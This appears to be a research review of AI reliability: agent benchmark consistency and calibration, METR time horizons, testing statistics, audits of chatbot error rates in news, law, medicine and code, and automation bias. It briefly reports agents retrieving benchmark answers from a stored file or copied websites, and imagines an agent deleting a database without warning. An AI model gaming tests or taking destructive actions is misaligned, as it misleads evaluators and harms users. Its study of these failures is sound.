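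When tools failed, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA. Rewording the questions lowered accuracy more. One agent with an accuracy of 46.7% kept only 69% of it, so it would answer about 32% of the reworded questions correctly. Rabanser and colleagues found this surprising, because a broken tool seems a more serious obstacle than a different phrasing. An agent can usually see that a tool has failed and try again, but it may have no sign that it has misread a question.

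Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. All the agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench, though the newer Claude models were somewhat better. Discrimination also generally improved on τ-bench, but it started so low that most agents' confidence was still about as useful as chance for picking out failures. On GAIA, discrimination did not improve, and in some recent models it got worse. The most accurate agent on GAIA (79.2%) had the lowest discrimination (0.57), so about one in five of its answers was wrong and its confidence gave users very little help in finding which ones.

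The most recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Across both benchmarks, the share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67% for the worst agent to 99% for the best.

These results cover only two benchmarks, and the 26 airline tasks are a very small sample. On each benchmark, the researchers tried only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A different scaffold could change the results considerably. Turning off random word choice may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The safety scores depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older model that can make mistakes.

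Another problem with GAIA was that agents could find the correct answers in a file stored alongside the question or on websites that had copied the benchmark. Before the final version, the researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked the main websites.

### Whether higher accuracy would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to remain well short of perfect accuracy, because researchers keep creating harder benchmarks as models improve. Reliability will therefore still need to be measured separately. This would be unnecessary if an agent were always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent. They compare this to fairness, because a system that never makes mistakes can't make more of them for one group of people than for another.

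High accuracy limits inconsistency well before it reaches 100%. If an agent fails 1% of its attempts on average, its pass^8 is at least 92%, however its failures are spread. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it is at least 99.2%. Inconsistency would therefore become less important as accuracy rose, even if nobody worked on reducing inconsistency directly.

The same argument doesn't work for severity or warning. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts could still delete a database when it does, and it might not express any doubt beforehand. The GAIA results show that higher accuracy doesn't always come with better discrimination.

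The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also needs some care, because the two scales aren't directly comparable. An agent that averaged 16.7% accuracy across the two benchmarks still scored 0.69 for overall reliability, and the best agent scored 0.87. Because reliability scores start high, they have much less room to improve than accuracy scores. The researchers also designed their metrics so that greater accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them, though they chose the metrics before running the experiments to avoid favouring a particular result.

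In their essay on the draft, Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight-line projection of the trend would take agents to 100% reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. The data can't yet test this expectation because no agent has an overall score above 90%.

### Time horizons

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

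METR runs each agent six times on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve reaches 80%.

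The 80% horizon is usually much shorter than the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post about METR's results for GPT-5, gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If the curve through these two points held at higher success rates, GPT-5's 90% horizon would be about nine minutes and its 99% horizon about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others.

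An average success rate of 50% can also combine tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it always fails. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate on these tasks was about 50%, but it would have completed only a little over a third of them in all six runs.

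*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Long horizons are harder to measure, and in May 2026 METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The longest horizon at 80% success on METR's chart in early 2026 was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

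These figures come from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin emphasizes that the tasks seldom require an agent to deal with other people or programs and seldom penalize mistakes, as METR acknowledges. An agent that succeeds by trial and error could do much worse in a job where the first failure has serious consequences.

Data from AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March, the rates were 23% and 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

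Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. The estimates were 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after the OpenAI figure was adjusted upward for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. These differ from METR's four hours partly because the sources measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows it might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as four hours could therefore take as little as 24 minutes for an employee who knows the project.

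That would explain most of the gap for Claude Mythos Preview, but the companies' data include newer models. Naam estimates from a general index of AI capability that these models should have METR horizons 33 to 41 times as long as those seen in real work. The estimate of this larger gap depends on the index still predicting time horizons accurately, which is uncertain.

### How many tests a low failure rate requires

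An 80% success rate is far too low for an agent that moves money without supervision. A company that wants to show that its agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks can work out how many tests it needs with a short calculation.

If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* runs with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, that upper limit is 1%. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without such a failure, which is one reason aviation engineers also have to analyse how a system could fail.

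Current agent tests are far too small to establish very low failure rates. METR's evaluations involve about 1,000 runs per model, so even a perfect record would only show that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The Princeton study's 26 airline tasks, run five times each, could at best show a rate below 2.3%.

Even that figure is too generous, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks. If an agent always fails on a kind of request that the test doesn't include, more repetitions won't reveal the problem. A perfect record on only 26 different tasks is consistent with an agent failing on up to 11% of the tasks it will meet. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* therefore separates variation between runs, between tasks and between broader scenarios.

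The evaluator also has to recognize every failure. If a grading program catches only half of them, the company needs 60,000 runs with no reported failure to support the same claim. If the program wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 runs, it will produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 runs, and somebody will have to investigate each one.

This assumes that conditions stay the same. Suppose a company's agent handles 5,000 tasks a month. The agent would have to run for six months without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, each version will handle only 10,000 tasks, and even with no failures that would only show a rate below about 1 in 3,300. Pan and colleagues say that companies should document every such change and retest the parts of the system it affects.

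An agent's failure rate can change even if the agent does not. A booking system that fails only on group bookings will fail twice as often if the share of group bookings doubles.

Testers can find failures faster by concentrating on difficult conditions, such as corrupted data or broken tools. Pan and colleagues recommend this because ordinary tests may rarely include the most dangerous situations. But the resulting failure rate applies only to those difficult conditions, and a company can't convert it into a rate for normal use without knowing how often they occur.

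After release, a company can estimate an agent's failure rate from real use if it records how many tasks the agent attempted and how many it failed. It also has to allow for failures that come in clusters. Pan and colleagues show why with 2017 to 2019 data on how often self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. A standard analysis found weak evidence that Waymo's rate per mile was falling. But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as that analysis assumed, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

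## How often deployed systems give wrong answers

Since 2025, broadcasters, fact-checkers and university researchers have audited the chatbots and search engines that the public uses by asking them questions and counting the errors. Most of these audits test the whole product, including its web search, so they are closer to everyday use than closed-book benchmarks. The error rates they report range from about 4% to more than 60%, largely because the auditors count different things.

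### News

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant. On each point, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues.

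The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing sources and links to pages that did not support the answer. Accuracy problems were second, at 20%. Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate, because 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with 24% or less for each of the other assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34%. All four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%, so switching assistants would have done little to protect a reader from wrong facts.

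Many of the factual errors were outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died in April 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation, such as altered or invented words. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added about local and national issues.

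The BBC had run a smaller study on answers from December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time. The share of BBC answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The earlier study used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the later one used free versions, so the comparison understates the progress if the paid versions are better.

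Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organization, reused the study's design and presented similar results in January 2026, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026).

Newer models did much better on a narrower test. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details in news articles. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from each day's articles from six BBC services over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

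People usually ask about the news without listing possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the five answer options from one day's news questions, the average error rate rose from 13.1% to about 29%.

Gemini had the worst results in the EBU study and the best in this one. The two studies tested different models and applied different standards. Suzgun and colleagues would accept a correct answer with a useless link, but the broadcasters would not. In the newer study, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources less often than any other chatbot but ranked third for accuracy.

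More than 70% of the errors in the newer study occurred because the chatbot found nothing useful or relied on a source that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language sources put it at 10–12%. A chatbot that gave the English figure counted as wrong, although it had not made the figure up. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

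The models did far worse on questions that contained a mistake. The researchers changed small details of real events, as a user who misremembered them might. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

In another 2026 audit, on politics and public affairs, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The figure rose to 90% when bias and poor choice of sources were also counted as failures. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations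 were also the most likely to contain buried errors.

The British fact-checking organization Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots were usually right, but that some of their answers changed from day to day. On some days, several correctly said that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on others they said 2022. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

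In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims just before it published articles correcting them, and counted 39 major errors in five months. An error rate can't be calculated from that count without the total number of answers. The timing also made the task harder, because the chatbots could not yet find Full Fact's corrections.

None of these figures shows whether people would get better information without AI, but NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with ordinary search results. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, to write 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the search results did.

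The comparison favored the search engines, because a page of results failed only if all its relevant links gave false information. A page could pass and still include misleading links. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

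The chatbots did well here, which seems to conflict with their poor results on altered news questions. One likely reason for the difference is that fact-checkers and journalists often rebut state propaganda, so a search can find the rebuttal, but they don't write articles to correct one reader's faulty memory of a date.

### AI summaries in search results

More than 2 billion people see Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many of its search results. The start-up Oumi tested them for the *New York Times* with the SimpleQA questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February, when they ran on Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

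The answers also became harder to check. The share of correct answers that a reader could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Together, the two results mean that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%. The upgrade helped users who accept the summary without checking it, but hurt those who follow the links.

Google told The Deep View that the study had "serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that an AI model did the grading, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. Errors in the answer key or the grading could make the 91% figure too high or too low. But they would probably affect both rounds similarly, so they are a weaker objection to the finding that accuracy improved.

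In March and April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 searches that were popular at the time, and Google showed a summary for 7,583 of them. They used a language model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its summary cited.

| Result of the check | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The cited pages clearly support the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
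| They support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| They conflict with one another | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024 (one page gives 2023) |
| They contradict the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
| They do not mention it | 7.0% | A particular website sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to the study's main figure of 11% unsupported claims. This figure measures whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true. The 7% for claims that the cited pages don't mention may be too high, because the researchers could not read social media and video pages, and the summaries cited YouTube more often than any other website. When two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

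The summaries cited websites that were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results for the same search. But Xu and colleagues found that the sources' credibility had little to do with whether a summary represented them faithfully.

About half of the searches concerned sport and only 278 concerned health, so the study reveals little about medical searches. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, an older feature that highlights a passage from a single web page, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. At least one of them must have been wrong or incomplete in many of those cases, but the figure does not show which. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the same audit found that the vast majority of the AI Overviews left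 out basic medical safeguards.

An early Columbia University study of AI search tools in general found a much worse result: they were wrong more than 60% of the time when they cited news (Nolan, 2025, *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*). The study tested attribution, so its result is more comparable to the EBU's sourcing figure than to Oumi's measure of accuracy.

### Legal research

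Legal research tools should have an advantage over ordinary chatbots because they search a database of real legal documents before they answer. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put just over 200 questions to commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a hallucination, depending on the tool. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the same questions.

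The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The second kind is hard to notice because a lawyer who checks only that the cited case exists will find that it does. Courts have punished lawyers for citing invented cases and for misdescribing real ones. The study shows that looking up documents reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Its error rates describe products from 2024, so they are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

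### Medicine

Doctors increasingly use AI to write notes from recordings of their consultations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown et al., 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes against transcripts. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those hallucinations to be major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was higher, at 3.45%.

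If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, a doctor who approves ten notes of 30 sentences each will sign about four hallucinated sentences unless someone catches them. Omissions are harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember what the patient said. The researchers reported that better prompts brought major errors below published rates for notes written by people. But the experiment used transcripts, and notes from a busy clinic also depend on how accurately the software transcribes the conversation.

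Public chatbots have much higher error rates in tests of health advice, partly because researchers choose difficult questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots on 250 questions. The chatbots declined to answer only two, and none produced a fully accurate list of references. The researchers worded the questions to invite bad answers and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem.

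When judging urgency, the 2024 models in the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues recommended the right action only about 56% of the time, even when they had all the facts.

It is hard to tell whether medical error rates are falling. Heydari and Alavi searched for studies published up to July 2026 for *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026). Only five of the 21 sources they included were empirical, and differing definitions of hallucination made results hard to compare. One of the five tested eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems and found that 75% of them overlooked contraindications, which are reasons a patient should not take a drug. This figure is a share of systems rather than answers, so it can't be compared with the 1.47% for clinical notes.

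### Invented software packages

When a model writes code, it often names packages, which are pieces of software that programmers can install from a public registry. An invented package is easier to identify than most errors because anyone can check whether the registry lists it.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026 and later checked the package names in their answers against the live Python and JavaScript registries. The questions came from a study of 2024 models, so the two sets of results can be compared directly.

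| Model | Invented names out of all package mentions | Responses with an invented name | Responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per mention but the best rate per response. It gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and a response without code can't contain a package name. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so it might do better in normal use.

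The best rate has not improved since 2024, when the best model invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned and the commercial average was 5.2%. Open models averaged 21.7% then, while DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the newer study, now matches the commercial ones. But it is only one leading model, and smaller open models may still be much worse. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their measured rates too low.

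Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. The later rates are lower mainly because the old method treated some correct code as wrong. Python programmers sometimes install a package under one name and refer to it in their code by another, and the old method counted the second name as made up.

Users usually notice an invented package because the installation fails, unless an attacker has registered the name and filled the package with malicious software. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. A coding agent that checks the registry before suggesting a package could avoid most of these errors, but the study did not test agents.

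### Developers' own measurements

AI companies can measure errors on the questions their users ask, which outsiders can't see. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported the share of responses with at least one major factual error, using prompts chosen to represent ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with web search switched on. The share was 4.8% for GPT-5 in its slower reasoning mode, compared with 22.0% for o3, the reasoning model it replaced. It was 11.6% for GPT-5's faster mode, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o.

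These are large improvements between successive models on similar questions, and better evidence of a trend than two unrelated audits would be. But another AI model did the grading, so any errors it missed went uncounted. OpenAI also chose the prompts and decided which errors counted as major.

GPT-4o was the default model in the free version of ChatGPT when the broadcasters tested it, and they found significant accuracy problems in about a fifth of its answers. That is close to OpenAI's figure of 20.6% for GPT-4o. The match may be luck, since the questions and definitions were different, but it at least suggests that the broadcasters' accuracy figure was not wildly exaggerated.

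### Why the rates cannot be averaged

Audits count errors in different units, which can produce very different error rates for the same output. The search summaries that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims each, and the cited pages contradicted, or disagreed about, 4.1% of the claims. If those claims were spread at random, about 42% of the summaries would contain at least one. The share would be lower if they cluster in a few summaries.

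The choice of questions matters as much. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU study found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. At those rates, someone who asked nine questions like the World Cup one for every question like the trade war one would get an answer with a significant issue about 13% of the time, compared with about 29% for someone who asked equal numbers of each.

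Auditors often deliberately choose questions that are likely to produce errors. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, but it tested them on only ten false claims already spreading online. This measures how chatbots handle misinformation, not how often they are wrong in general. Suzgun and colleagues, by contrast, tested an unusually favourable case, since BBC stories are easy to find online, and they expect worse results for less prominent news outlets.

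The product version also affects the result. The EBU chose free versions because most people probably use them, so its figures may not apply to a business with a paid subscription. Two products from the same company can also differ. *Can you trust AI?*, a consumer test by Which?, found Google's AI Overviews better than its Gemini chatbot on legal and health questions but worse on money and travel.

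Companies sometimes change their products in response to an audit. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. A second test with the same questions would show fewer errors even if the summaries were no better on other subjects.

Errors also vary in severity, even within a single study. Perplexity told Czech users that the law prohibits surrogacy, when Czech law does not regulate it, and that mistake could affect a major decision. ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience", when its source had suggested he lacked "preparation". Journalists had reason to object to both errors, but the second would harm few readers.

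Most of the auditors also have an interest in the result. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) announced that its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. NewsGuard's business is rating news sources, and its ratings are worth more if chatbots spread falsehoods. AI companies have the opposite interest when they measure their own products or dispute other people's figures. These interests can influence which questions an auditor asks, what counts as an error, and which figure goes in the headline, though they don't make a result wrong.

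## What people do with a confident wrong answer

A wrong answer from a chatbot does little harm if the reader notices the mistake and looks the matter up. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or against one's own better evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. Since 2025, several teams have measured it with language models, mostly by giving people advice they knew was wrong.

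### How an error gets past its reader

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who work with automated systems. Automation bias can lead both experts and novices to follow wrong advice, as when a doctor adopts a mistaken diagnosis. It can also lead them to miss a problem the system didn't flag, as when a nurse doesn't examine a patient because no sepsis alert went off.

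People probably accept a chatbot's errors partly because the answers are well written. A person who explains something smoothly often knows the subject, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Some of the German trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* named fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, called the effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

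A plausible answer also gives people a reason to stop looking. Doctors call it premature closure when they settle on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. Someone who believes a chatbot's wrong answer thinks the question is settled, but would have known it was still open if the chatbot had said "I don't know."

Readers can miss omissions in medical advice, as they can in AI-written clinical notes. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. More than 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something important.

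Checking also takes time. A reader can confirm the capital of a country in seconds, but checking a summary of a long contract may mean reading the contract. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

Even people whose job is to check for errors may miss rare ones. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job leaves the operator to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. The operator also gets less practice at the work, and so may be less able to take over when the system fails.

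### When checking is worth the cost

Some unchecked errors result from a reasonable decision. If an answer has a chance *p* of being wrong, an error costs *C* and a check costs *c*, then a check that catches every error pays only if

*p* × *C* > *c*

If a check costs $5 and an error costs $200, the break-even error rate is 5/200, or 2.5%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers at these prices.

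| Error rate and policy | Cost of checks | Errors that get through | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong, check every answer | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 5% wrong, check none | $0 | 50 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2% wrong, check every answer | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| 2% wrong, check none | $0 | 20 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 2% wrong, check only 100 flagged answers | $500 | 4 | $800 | $1,300 |

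With the less accurate system, a sensible user checks everything and no errors get through. When the error rate falls to 2%, the same user saves $1,000 by no longer checking, and 20 errors get through. The more accurate system leaves the user better off but lets more wrong answers through. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where high accuracy can make the remaining errors more likely to go unnoticed. Lecture slides on a NASA training site describe the same trade-off in automation generally, with larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails.

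In the last row, the system marks 100 of its answers as doubtful, and these include 16 of its 20 errors. The marked answers are wrong 16% of the time, so they are well worth checking, while the others are wrong less than 0.5% of the time. If the system gives all its answers in the same confident tone, the user has to check all of them or none.

The break-even rate depends on who bears the loss, how many errors the check catches, and how large the loss is. If the user bears only $50 of the $200 loss and a customer bears the rest, checking saves the user money only when more than 10% of answers are wrong. If the user bears the full $200 but the check catches only half the errors, the break-even rate is 5%. If an error costs $20,000, a perfect $5 check breaks even when just one answer in 4,000 is wrong. People who reasonably skip checking restaurant recommendations could therefore cause disastrous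 harm if they do the same with drug doses.

Most users don't know a system's error rate and have to judge it from experience. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, about 36% of users will see no errors in their first 50 answers. Many people would take 50 right answers in a row as a good reason to check less. But that record is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%, more than twice the break-even rate in the example. Someone who has stopped checking will also notice fewer errors, and so get little evidence that they should start again.

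### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

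Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second. If the errors had no effect on the other half of the cases, they lowered reasoning scores on the affected cases by about 28 points.

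The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan, in which doctors trained to use AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources. The two trials may have used different cases, but a doctor with an assistant that is sometimes wrong might still do better than a doctor without one.

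Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

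These experiments included far more errors than a good system would make, because researchers need enough of them to measure the effect. Results from a more accurate system look less alarming. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 of those 120 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

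Even a low rate of automation bias can cancel out the benefit of AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 estimates in which pathology experts, with AI support, judged whether a measurement was above or below a 25% threshold. The experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake, but 38, or about 7% of all the estimates, replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

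Automation bias is harder to detect in ordinary clinics, where nobody plants errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had help from a chatbot to notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no sign that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale. That is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention.

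### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied the same problem outside medicine. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem.

The three experiments involved 1,372 people and seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which followed hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others with the tempting wrong answer and a confident explanation.

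The table shows the share of puzzles that participants got right. The last two columns include everyone who had access to the assistant, whether or not they used it.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant gives right answer | Assistant gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

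In the first experiment, participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it about 80% of the time. That figure exaggerates the assistant's influence, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall in overall accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the assistant affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points.

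People with access to the assistant got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for those without it, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But average confidence rose much more than accuracy, from 65% to 77%, and it did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers.

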